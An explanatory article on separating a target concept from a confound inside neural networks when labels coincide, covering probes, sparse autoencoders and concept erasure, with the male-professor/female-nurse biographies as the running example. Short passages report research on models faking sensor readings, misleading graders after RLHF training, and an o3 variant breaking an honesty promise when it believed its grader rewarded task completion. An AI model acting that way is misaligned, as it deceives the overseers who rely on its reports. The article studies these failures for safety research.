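# Separating correlated concepts inside models when labels cannot tell them apart

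## What does it mean that labels cannot tell two concepts apart?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most modern classifiers learn from examples that people have already sorted, and the category attached to each example is its label. A label gives the correct category but not the reason for it. The concept that developers want the classifier to use is called the target, and another property that coincides with it in the examples is called a confound. A classifier can therefore get every label right by detecting only the confound.

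Real cases are easy to find. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, and a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right although its reward came from collecting a coin. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors already thought were cancerous.

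The usual solution is to find and label examples where target and confound disagree, such as healthy patients at the hospital that sees most of the pneumonia cases. Labels on such examples are disambiguating labels. Sometimes nobody can supply them, because the data contain no such examples or people do not know the right answers. For these cases, a family of methods tries to separate the two concepts using the internals of the trained network.

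### Male professors and female nurses

Much of this work uses *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 English biographies of people in 28 occupations, collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography opens with a sentence naming the person's occupation. The researchers removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which gave them only two genders, a simplification they acknowledge.

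Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned these biographies into a worst case. They trained a classifier only on male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1:

| | Professor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Man | in the training data, label 0 | missing |
| Woman | missing | in the training data, label 1 |

The two filled cells make up the ambiguous set, so "Is this person a nurse?" and "Is this person a woman?" have the same answer for every biography in it. For testing, Marks and colleagues also built a balanced set, with equal numbers of biographies from all four cells.

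Profession and gender are unrelated in the balanced set, so a perfect profession detector would score 100% on profession and 50% on gender, and a perfect gender detector would score the reverse. Marks and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and it scored 87.4% on gender and 61.9% on profession. Its profession accuracy is a on the two cells it trained on, where a right answer about profession is also right about gender, and b on the two missing cells, where a right answer about profession is wrong about gender. Then (a + b)/2 = 61.9% and (a + 100% − b)/2 = 87.4%, so a is about 99% and b is about 24.5%. The classifier was nearly perfect on the kinds of biography it had seen and far worse than chance on the rest. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its profession accuracy on the worst of the four cells, was 24.4%, so it must have failed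 about equally on male nurses and female professors.

Deleting the words that reveal gender only partly helps. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mrs" from the full dataset. Within the same occupation, the classifiers still identified men's and women's occupations correctly at different rates, and the gap still correlated with the share of women in the occupation. For a classifier that only registers which words occur, that correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Many other words also indicate gender. This approach also requires knowing beforehand that gender is the confound.

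### What there is to look at inside a network

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers, a vector of activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from these activations. The usual kind is linear, with a weight vector v and a number b that are trained to fit the labels. For an input with activations z, it outputs "yes" if z · v + b is greater than zero and "no" otherwise. The hope is that the concept varies along the direction of v in activation space. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) examines how often it doesn't in an image network. The biographies classifier is a linear probe of Pythia's activations.

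The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two claims, that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors and that the length of each vector gives the strength of the concept. Good evidence supports the hypothesis for some concepts, but evidence from some models counts against extending it to all concepts. A related idea, superposition, is that a network can store many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that each concept is absent from most inputs. That would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

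A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction of length one, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction on this input. Nearly all the strengths are zero. A direction together with its strength is a feature. The vector b is a constant bias, and the error ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions.

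A person who inspects features sees nothing of what is in the error term, which held between 1% and 15% of the variance in Marks and colleagues' SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on a larger model, GPT-4, in which researchers replaced activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. Text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Neurons are another possible unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

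A probe can show that a direction carries information about gender, but the network may not use that information. Ablation tests whether it does by setting a feature, neuron or direction to zero, or to its average value, and running the rest of the network as before. If m is some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct label, then the effect of a feature is m with the feature at zero minus m with the feature unchanged. A large effect on the ambiguous set shows that the classifier relies on the feature, but it doesn't show whether the feature represents nursing or womanhood.

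### Two classifiers that always agree

Samuel Marks put the general problem into a precise form in 2024, under the name of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. It has these ingredients:

- a task described in ordinary words, such as "classify these people by profession", which fixes a full range D of inputs and their correct answers;
- two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, one of which does the intended task while the other does something related, so that one is more accurate on D;
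- an ambiguous part A of that range, on which C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x.

Someone must decide whether C₁ or C₂ is more accurate on D. They can draw examples from A and inspect both networks' activations on those examples. They are not allowed to see the correct label for any input on which C₁ and C₂ disagree, because a few such labels would be enough to show which classifier is more accurate.

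The problem has two versions. In the hard version, there are no task inputs from outside A, labelled or unlabelled, but unrelated material is allowed, such as the text on which the language model originally trained. The relaxed version adds unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree. In the biography example, the hard version means that nobody has a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. In the relaxed version, some are available, but without their occupations. Researchers can use them to see that the classifiers disagree about certain people, and may also learn what those people have in common. Research on measurement tampering, where a model may fake the sensor readings that its overseers rely on, uses the relaxed version.

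The biographies experiment does not match this statement exactly, since Marks and colleagues had one classifier to judge and no well-behaved counterpart to compare it with, which probably makes the task harder. The boundary between the two versions is also less clear than it looks. General web text includes many female professors, so a person who interprets a feature by reading the web passages where it is strongest has, in a loose sense, seen inputs from outside A. A feature that responds to "she" would look like a gender feature even to someone who had read only the ambiguous biographies. But those biographies alone could never rule out that the feature responds to "she" only when "she" is a nurse. That hypothesis is implausible for pronouns in a small model, but similar ones may be harder to dismiss for subtler concepts in larger models.

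The problem becomes serious when people train a model by approving answers they cannot check, because "true" and "looks true to the grader" then fit the same labels. In the experiments of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), such training raised human approval but did not necessarily raise correctness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training based only on feedback about behaviour is not guaranteed to produce a model that reports what it believes, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

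### Why more of the same data does not help

If a developer distrusts the biographies classifier and collects a million more biographies of male professors and female nurses, the nurse detector and the woman detector will still give the same answer on every one. Their accuracy will therefore be equal, as it was on the first thousand. Holding out some of the data as a test set won't distinguish them either, because it will also contain only male professors and female nurses.

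D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline selects only for held-out accuracy, its choice among these predictors is arbitrary. The team tested production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records by retraining each one with changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same, but accuracy on stress tests varied between the retrained copies.

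The biographies classifier's result was less random, since it relied heavily on gender, presumably because gender is easier to read from Pythia's activations than profession is. But this reliance came from the network and the training method, not from the labels.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe can score well by detecting the wrong concept. They trained a probe to detect a concept such as horses and collected the horseless pictures it classified as horses. Then they trained a new probe using those pictures in place of real horse pictures. Averaged over 148 concepts, probes trained without any examples of their target reached 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

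### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a cleverer algorithm cannot work out from the data which concept is the real one, even in a milder case where target and confound disagree on about a third of the examples. Its example fits a well-known test with handwritten digits, where each digit has a shape (0 or 1) and a colour (red or green), and the data come from two batches of equal size.

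Two worlds with different target concepts can produce exactly the same data. In the first, shape is the target. The label matches the shape 75% of the time, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one batch and 90% in the other. In the second, colour is the target. The label matches the colour 85% of the time, and the shape matches the label 80% of the time in one batch and 70% in the other. When the two batches are mixed in equal parts, shape matches the label in 75% of examples in both worlds, colour does in 85%, and both do in 63.75%. Lin and colleagues prove that a rival explanation of this kind exists very generally.

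In their experiment, an algorithm called EIIL, which guesses the batches itself, seemed to be an exception to the result only because its built-in assumptions happened to favour shape. It reached 67.2% on test data when shape was the target, but 17.8% when colour was. A method that knew the true batches scored 66.4% and 84.7% on the same two tasks, because it could check which feature kept a steady relation to the label across batches.

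With complete correlation even the batches are useless, if every professor is a man in all of them. Imagine two developers, one who wants to detect nurses and one who wants to detect women. Both send the same file of biographies with the same labels. Any automatic procedure that works from the file alone must return the same classifier to both of them, and so it must fail one. Adding the activations does not break the tie, because the same network computes them from the same biographies. Methods that look inside the model therefore cannot conjure up the missing information. What they can do is open up new places where outside information may enter, and it can come from several sources:

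- Other text. Ordinary writing mentions plenty of male nurses, so a network that has read a lot of it may hold gender and nursing apart even though the ambiguous set never does. Marks and colleagues interpreted their features with passages from The Pile, a large public text collection, and used no further biographies.
- A person's judgement of features. Someone reads the passages where a feature is strongest and decides whether a profession classifier has any business using it. SHIFT, the method that Marks and colleagues introduced, ablates the features that fail this check. It depends on the person being able to recognise the confound on sight, which is easy for gender and much less so for "what educated people believe".
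- Paired inputs. The same biography written once with "he" and once with "she" isolates gender without any occupation label, though somebody must already suspect gender. Højmark and colleagues paired models instead. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that implied opposite things about what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. With a late version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time.
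- Assumptions about how networks store concepts, for example that each concept has its own direction and that few are active at once. If a network stores profession and gender along a single direction, ablating that direction removes both. Sharkey and colleagues also note that SAEs often have no small set of features for the concept a researcher cares about. SAEs trained on general text, for instance, mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them.

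## What does a probe learn when two concepts coincide?

A probe trained on the ambiguous set usually learns a mixture of the target and the confound. The proportions depend on how strongly and how cleanly the network's activations represent each one.

### A probe in two dimensions

Let T stand for the target and N for the confound, each either +1 or −1. In the biographies, T = +1 could mean "nurse" and N = +1 "woman". Suppose that a network's activations consist of two numbers. The first carries T with strength 1, the second carries N with strength 2, and both contain random noise of the same size:

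x = (1·T, 2·N) + noise

T and N always agree on the ambiguous set, so the female nurses have an average activation of (1, 2) and the male professors have an average of (−1, −2). A difference-of-means probe subtracts the professors' average from the nurses' average and uses the result as its weight vector. Here the result is (2, 4), which points in the same direction as (1, 2). Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a person's score:

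score = 1·(1·T) + 2·(2·N) = T + 4N, plus noise

The confound's strength affects the score through both the activation and the weight, so a confound twice as strong as the target has four times its influence. If the target is profession and the confound is gender, a female nurse scores 1 + 4 = 5 on average and a male professor scores −5. A male nurse averages 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies him as a professor, and a female professor averages 3, so it classifies her as a nurse.

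If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this probe classifies 98.7% of the ambiguous set correctly, but only 9.0% of the people for whom T and N disagree. On a balanced set it would score 53.9% on profession and 94.9% on gender. Marks and colleagues measured a less extreme gap, with 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender. No linear probe could fit the training data better. Using only the first activation would classify 84.1% of the ambiguous set correctly, and using only the second would classify 97.7%. The mixture is more accurate than either, so training for accuracy on the ambiguous set will produce it.

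*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a real case in which two concepts coincide completely. Researchers who look for different kinds of reasoning inside language models often take the problems for each kind from a different test. Sahoo and colleagues did this with 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive problems (abduction means finding the best explanation), and probed Qwen3-14B, an open language model. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A second probe, trained to identify the source test, was bound to reach 100% as well because the two sets of labels are the same.

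The team then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the source test, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%, and the team concluded that it had detected only the format of the tests. But the source labels are also the reasoning labels, so the subtraction would also remove a genuine reasoning signal, and the drop in accuracy can't settle which one the probe had detected. The team's other experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on the labels in the same way. Pushing the activations from the average for one kind of reasoning towards the average for another did not have a significantly greater effect than pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286). The model's written reasoning also resembled the intended kind in only 42.5% of cases, against 33.3%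 by chance.

### How signal, noise and counterexamples set the mix

Suppose now that the activations carry T with strength a and N with strength b. The difference-of-means probe gives the score a²T + b²N, whatever the noise. Other probes take the noise into account. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, describes a difference-of-means probe with a correction based on how the activations vary. In the two-dimensional example, such a correction divides each weight by the variance of the noise on its axis:

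score = (a²/σ_T²)·T + (b²/σ_N²)·N

Here σ_T and σ_N are the standard deviations of the noise on the two axes. With strengths 1 and 2 and equal noise, this is T + 4N again. But if the noise on the confound's axis has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the score becomes T + N/4, and a male nurse scores 0.75 and is classified correctly. The labels are the same in both cases, so whether the probe tracks profession or gender depends on which one has the stronger signal relative to noise in the network.

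In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They made a feature more available by scaling it up along with its noise, which left its predictivity unchanged. They then compared each trained model with the best possible classifier for the same data, which also relies somewhat on the confound when it is correlated with the intended feature. Linear models came close to this optimum. Networks with even one non-linear hidden layer relied too much on the more available feature, and deeper networks did so more. A linear probe therefore probably adds little bias of its own, but the deep network it reads from may already have made the confound easier to extract than the intended concept.

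How much a few counterexamples help depends on the probe. Suppose T and N agree in only 90% of the training examples, still with strengths 1 and 2 and equal noise. The gap between the average values of N in the two classes shrinks to 80% of its former size, and the difference-of-means score becomes T + 3.2N. The corrected probe improves more, because the counterexamples make the second activation vary within each class and the correction treats this variation as noise.

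| Training examples in which T and N agree | Difference of means | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | T + 4N | T + 4N |
| 90% | T + 3.2N | T + 1.3N |
| 70% | T + 1.6N | T + 0.4N |
| 50% | T | T |

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw this difference in their image network. Difference-of-means probes did well with few training pictures but did not improve with more, whereas ordinary trained probes improved. The researchers attribute this to the average giving each counterexample very little weight. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, the pasture stays in the average, but a trained probe can move its boundary to fit the hundredth picture. When the concepts coincide completely, there are no counterexamples, and the correction makes no difference, as the first row of the table shows.

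They also tested how much their probes depended on backgrounds by replacing the background of each test picture with a random one. The accuracy of ordinary trained probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. Another type of probe, which also learned from masks showing where the object is, scored only 63% on normal pictures but 59% on the altered ones. The masks supply information that the labels lack, but they would not help with a confound that has no location, such as a person's gender in a biography.

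### When the target alone would be enough

In the examples so far, the confound improves accuracy on the training data. It would be natural to expect a probe to ignore the confound if the target's own activations already gave every label correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this expectation is wrong. Their result assumes conditions that ought to favour a clean probe:

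- The activations keep target and confound in separate coordinates.
- The target's coordinates alone are enough to classify every training example correctly.
- For the training examples closest to the clean probe's boundary, the confound's coordinates would also give the correct label.

Under these conditions, a linear probe that maximises its margin gives the confound a nonzero weight. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the confound. This moves all the nearest examples further from the boundary, because the confound agrees with their labels. Other examples may move closer, but they started further away, so a small enough tilt leaves them outside the old margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one.

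The two-dimensional example shows the size of the incentive. Without noise, every training example is at (1, 2) or (−1, −2). A boundary that uses only T classifies every example correctly and is at a distance of 1 from both points. A boundary that uses the mixture (1, 2) also classifies every example correctly, but its distance from both points is √5, or about 2.24.

These conditions can arise in ordinary probe training. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, approaches the maximum-margin solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable in training, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were pictures. But the theorem shows only that the confound's weight isn't zero. The weight could be tiny, and experiments are needed to measure it.

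Kumar and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a probe relies on a confound. They compare its accuracy on examples where target and confound disagree with that of a clean reference probe. They train the reference probe on examples that all share one value of the confound, for instance only on women. This can't work on the ambiguous biographies, where every woman is a nurse, because the training set would contain only one class. A probe's reliance on the confound is also a problem for the main subject of their paper, erasure methods that use such probes to locate a confound.

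### Equally accurate probes with different amounts of confound

Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) begins with an argument that AUROC can miss a confound even on a balanced set.

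The scores T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1, both have an AUROC of 1. Under the second score, every positive example gets at least 1 − α, which is above zero, and every negative example gets at most −1 + α, which is below zero, so all the positives rank above all the negatives. With α = 0.9, a female nurse scores 1.9, a male nurse 0.1, a female professor −0.1 and a male professor −1.9. The score still separates the professions perfectly, but the gap between the female and the male nurse is nine times the gap between the male nurse and the female professor. As a measure of how much a biography resembles a nurse's, the score would reflect gender almost as much as occupation.

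Klein exposed the difference by editing texts so that only the confound changed. The experiments covered four pairs of target and confound:

- In restaurant reviews, the target was the opinion of the service and the confound was the opinion of the food. People had written the edited versions.
- In biographies of surgeons and nurses from *Bias in Bios*, the target was occupation and the confound was gender. A language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.
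- In Amazon product reviews, the target was negative sentiment and the confound was the presence of negations such as "not" and "never".
- In the same Amazon reviews, a separate experiment used first-person words such as "I" and "my" as the confound.

Two language models checked each edit, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. One of the two had also produced the edits to the biographies and the Amazon reviews. Klein probed two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, at seven depths, with 70 standard probes for each setting and model. These were difference-of-means probes, logistic regressions and a related regression method, all trained without confound labels. Each was trained on 2,000 texts in which target and confound agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

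The main measure is how far editing the confound moves the score, divided by the gap between the two target classes' average scores. For the score T + αN, this ratio is exactly α. The table shows results at 90% agreement for only the probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, with an AUROC within 0.01 of it.

| Target and confound | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
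|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

The biographies show the problem most clearly. Of the 70 standard probes of Qwen, 65 were equivalent to the best and ranked the biographies almost perfectly. But swapping the gender in a biography moved one of these probes' scores by 9% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, and another's by 42%. In the restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments on the food could move the "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. AUROC was not a reliable guide to which probes shifted less. Its rank correlation with the size of the shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models.

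An agreement of 90% is close to that in the original biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. The edits also seem good enough to support the result. Replacing neutral words with synonyms moved the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06, and when Klein planted a changed occupation in 50 of the accepted biographies, the two checking models together caught all 50. However, only the restaurant edits have human labels, and the exact size of the shifts in the restaurant data depends on which edits one accepts.

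### Whether the network or the training data is responsible

A probe might learn a confound because the language model itself links the two concepts, or because they are correlated in the probe's training data. The Amazon reviews help distinguish these explanations because negation is naturally related to sentiment, occurring in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%).

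Klein selected reviews so that each confound agreed with negative sentiment 90% of the time. Negation has a strong natural link to negative sentiment and first-person words have none, so negation should have had the larger effect if that link were responsible. But the median shift among competitive probes was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Part of this difference may come from the edits, since changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation but can also make the opinion harsher, which would push the score in the opposite direction. Measuring the increase over probes trained on balanced data largely corrects for this. That increase was 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation, so the probes learned the confound with no natural link to sentiment at least as easily as the one with a strong link.

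Removing the correlation from the training data removed most of the effect. For the biographies, the shift in the best Qwen probes was 0.09 to 0.42 at 90% agreement and 0.01 to 0.14 at 70%. At 50% agreement, the shift was within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and for both Amazon confounds. This fits the right-hand column of the earlier table, where the confound's share falls quickly once there are enough counterexamples. But those counterexamples have labels that distinguish the two concepts, and the ambiguous set has no such labels.

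The restaurant reviews were an exception. Even with balanced training data, changing the opinion of the food moved the service score of the best Qwen probes by 0.02 to 0.28. Klein attributes this to a heavy overlap between the directions for service and food in the activations. Their cosine was 0.65 to 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

Suppose the target concept T varies along a direction u and the confound N along a direction v, where u and v are unit vectors with cosine c between them. When the training data are balanced, N averages out and the difference of means points along u. The probe then scores a new input by its component along u, which is T + cN because v has a component c along u. In Klein's simulations, increasing the overlap from zero raised the standard probes' sensitivity to the confound by more than 0.8 but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03.

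A probe can avoid this by using a weight vector perpendicular to v, so that it responds to T and not to N. Trained classifiers tend to tilt this way when it helps them separate the classes. *The Geometry of Truth* treats the tilt as a weakness of logistic regression, since the vector no longer points along the direction in which truth varies. In its experiments, difference-of-means probes were about as accurate, and their directions had more effect on the model's outputs. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for image networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. They added artificial marks such as timestamps to medical images and measured the true direction of the mark by comparing each image with and without it. Difference-of-means vectors were closer to this direction at every layer, although the trained classifiers separated the images better.

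The two findings are compatible because adding or removing a concept requires the direction along which it varies, while reading it without interference requires a vector that ignores everything else. One vector can serve both purposes only if the concepts' directions don't overlap. When the concepts coincide completely, neither kind of probe can find either vector, because the difference between the class averages is always the sum of u and v, weighted by their strengths.

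### Choosing a cleaner probe

Since equally accurate probes differ so much, a developer could train many and keep the one that relies least on the confound. Klein tested two rules for choosing this probe without edited texts. One picks the probe with the highest AUROC on examples where target and confound disagree. The other considers only probes with nearly the best ordinary AUROC, and picks the one whose score is least informative about the confound among examples with the same target label.

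When the two concepts agreed on 90% of training examples, choosing probes using examples where the concepts disagreed reduced the average shift from 0.22 to 0.13 for the Qwen biographies, from 0.17 to 0.11 for first-person words and from 0.69 to 0.54 for the restaurant reviews. Ordinary AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. This rule made little difference for negation, where the shift was already about 0.04. The second rule was less reliable, and raised the shift for negation in Qwen from 0.04 to 0.07. Adding probes from which Klein had erased the known confound helped more, and reduced the shift for the Qwen biographies to 0.03.

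All of this requires confound labels, so the developer must already suspect the confound. Picking by disagreeing examples also requires labels that tell the two concepts apart. The second rule requires examples that share a target label but differ in the confound, such as male and female nurses, and the ambiguous set has none. The rules are useful when the two concepts usually coincide and somebody has labelled a few exceptions.

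Even then, a high score on the disagreeing examples alone can be misleading. T and N always disagree on these examples, so a probe that reverses N ranks them perfectly. The rule works in Klein's experiments because the candidates learned from data in which N mostly agreed with T, so training did not favor reversing N.

### What the probe reads and what the network uses

The network's own output may depend on something other than the mixture of concepts a probe learns. Two studies from 2026 compared the features that contribute to a probe's score with those that affect what the model writes.

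In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in the small model Gemma-2-2B. They used a tool similar to an SAE that expresses the contributions of a network's feed-forward layers as sums of a few features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the model's next word. Ablating the features that contributed only to the toxicity score reduced it from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word for any prompt. Across the four concepts, ablating the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases but barely changed the probe's score.

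The separation is striking, but the next word is often a poor test of whether a model uses a concept. For example, after a neutral report that quotes an insult, the next word might be "removed", and many features that affect this choice are unrelated to toxicity. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's own features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe and an output that matched more closely. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to deceptively answer "True" or "False" to questions about factual statements, and used a probe for whether a statement is true. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between the two answers was to the feature. The top 100 features in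 each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

Ablating features from both rankings changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. The same number of features from the probe's ranking alone changed about 6%, and random features changed 1%. When the team ranked features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

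The probe had still found something relevant, since removing its whole direction changed 18% of the answers. Much of the mismatch arose because the alignment ranking doesn't account for how active a feature is, and a feature that points along the probe but is rarely active has little effect. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, ablating them changed 17.6% of the answers. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one layer, but it is a reason to ablate a probe's features before assuming that the network uses them.

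Breaking a probe into features can also reveal a confound that is not apparent from its accuracy. Palit and colleagues examined a sentiment probe trained on film reviews. Its most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on positive and negative prompts. The feature seemed to detect the text's subject matter rather than its opinion. One of the main features behind the truthfulness probe responded to the names of cities and countries, probably because many of the false statements in the probe's training data were about geography.

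## Can a known confound be erased without losing the target?

Concept erasure means editing a network's activations so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. A developer who suspects that the biographies classifier relies on gender could erase gender before training the profession probe. Whether this works depends on which data the developer uses to find gender in the activations.

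### From INLP to LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out* (2020), begins with a linear probe for the confound. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, INLP replaces each activation vector x with

x − (x · w)·w

The result has no component along w, so the probe gives every input the same score. But a new probe can often still detect the confound along other directions, so INLP repeatedly trains a new probe and removes its direction until new probes fail.

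INLP's repeated projections damage the representation. In an experiment in *LEACE* (2023), 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions of BERT, an early language model, to remove parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). A classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Kumar and colleagues proved that each probe may also give weight to the target, in which case INLP removes part of the target along with the confound. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between the class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

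LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes this idea exact by requiring every coordinate of the edited activations to have zero covariance with the confound's label. For gender, this is equivalent to men and women having the same average edited activation.

If men and women have the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under the usual training losses. Each group's average score depends only on its average activation, so both groups get the same average score whatever the weights are. Individual scores can still vary around that average, but the usual losses are convex, so this variation can't lower the average loss. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier beats a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier could easily tell the groups apart if women's activations were widely scattered and men's were tightly clustered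 around the same average.

Many edits meet the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE removes only one dimension for a two-valued concept, and it removed 17 for the 18 parts of speech.

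In the full biographies dataset, gender and profession are correlated but far from identical. After LEACE, logistic regression could detect gender from BERT's last layer no better than chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier recognised fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the profession classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158, even though gender was still linearly undetectable across the whole population.

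### Why erasure fails on the ambiguous set

Every nurse in the ambiguous set is a woman and every professor is a man, so the gender labels and the profession labels are the same list of numbers. Their covariances with the activations must then be identical:

Cov(x, N) = Cov(x, T)

An edit that makes the left side zero also makes the right side zero. LEACE would make the average representation of nurses identical to that of professors, so a linear profession probe trained on the edited representations could only give everyone the same score.

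In the two-dimensional example, with x = (1·T, 2·N) plus noise, both covariances are (1, 2). Erasing that direction leaves only the perpendicular axis, (2, −1), and a person's score on this axis is

2·(1·T) − 1·(2·N) = 2T − 2N, plus noise

Female nurses and male professors both average zero. A male nurse averages 4 and a female professor −4, and with noise of standard deviation 1 in each activation, the sign of the score separates these two groups with 96% accuracy. So the edited activations contain useful information about exactly the people the original classifier got wrong. But the training data include none of these people, and no label shows which group has positive scores. A developer looking for nurses should count positive scores as "yes", while one looking for women should count negative scores as "yes". One reliable label for a male nurse would probably settle which sign to use,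 but that would be a disambiguating label, which the training data lack.

Stronger erasure doesn't help on the ambiguous set, where activations that contain no information about gender also contain none about profession. It does better on the biographies, where *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that goes beyond linear erasure and keeps roughly 13 to 18 percentage points more profession accuracy than competing methods at about the same level of erasure.

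### What a few counterexamples change

If the target and confound agree in only 90% of the data used for erasure, the covariance with gender is (0.8, 2), and the only score left after LEACE is proportional to 5T − 4N. The table shows each group's average score for different rates of agreement, scaled so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Agreement | Female nurse | Male nurse | Female professor | Male professor |
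|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.79 or −1.79 | −1.79 or 1.79 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.67 | −1.67 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.37 | −1.37 | −0.59 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

At 90% agreement, men and women have the same average score, as LEACE requires. But male nurses score far higher than female nurses, so gender still affects the score, now in the opposite direction.

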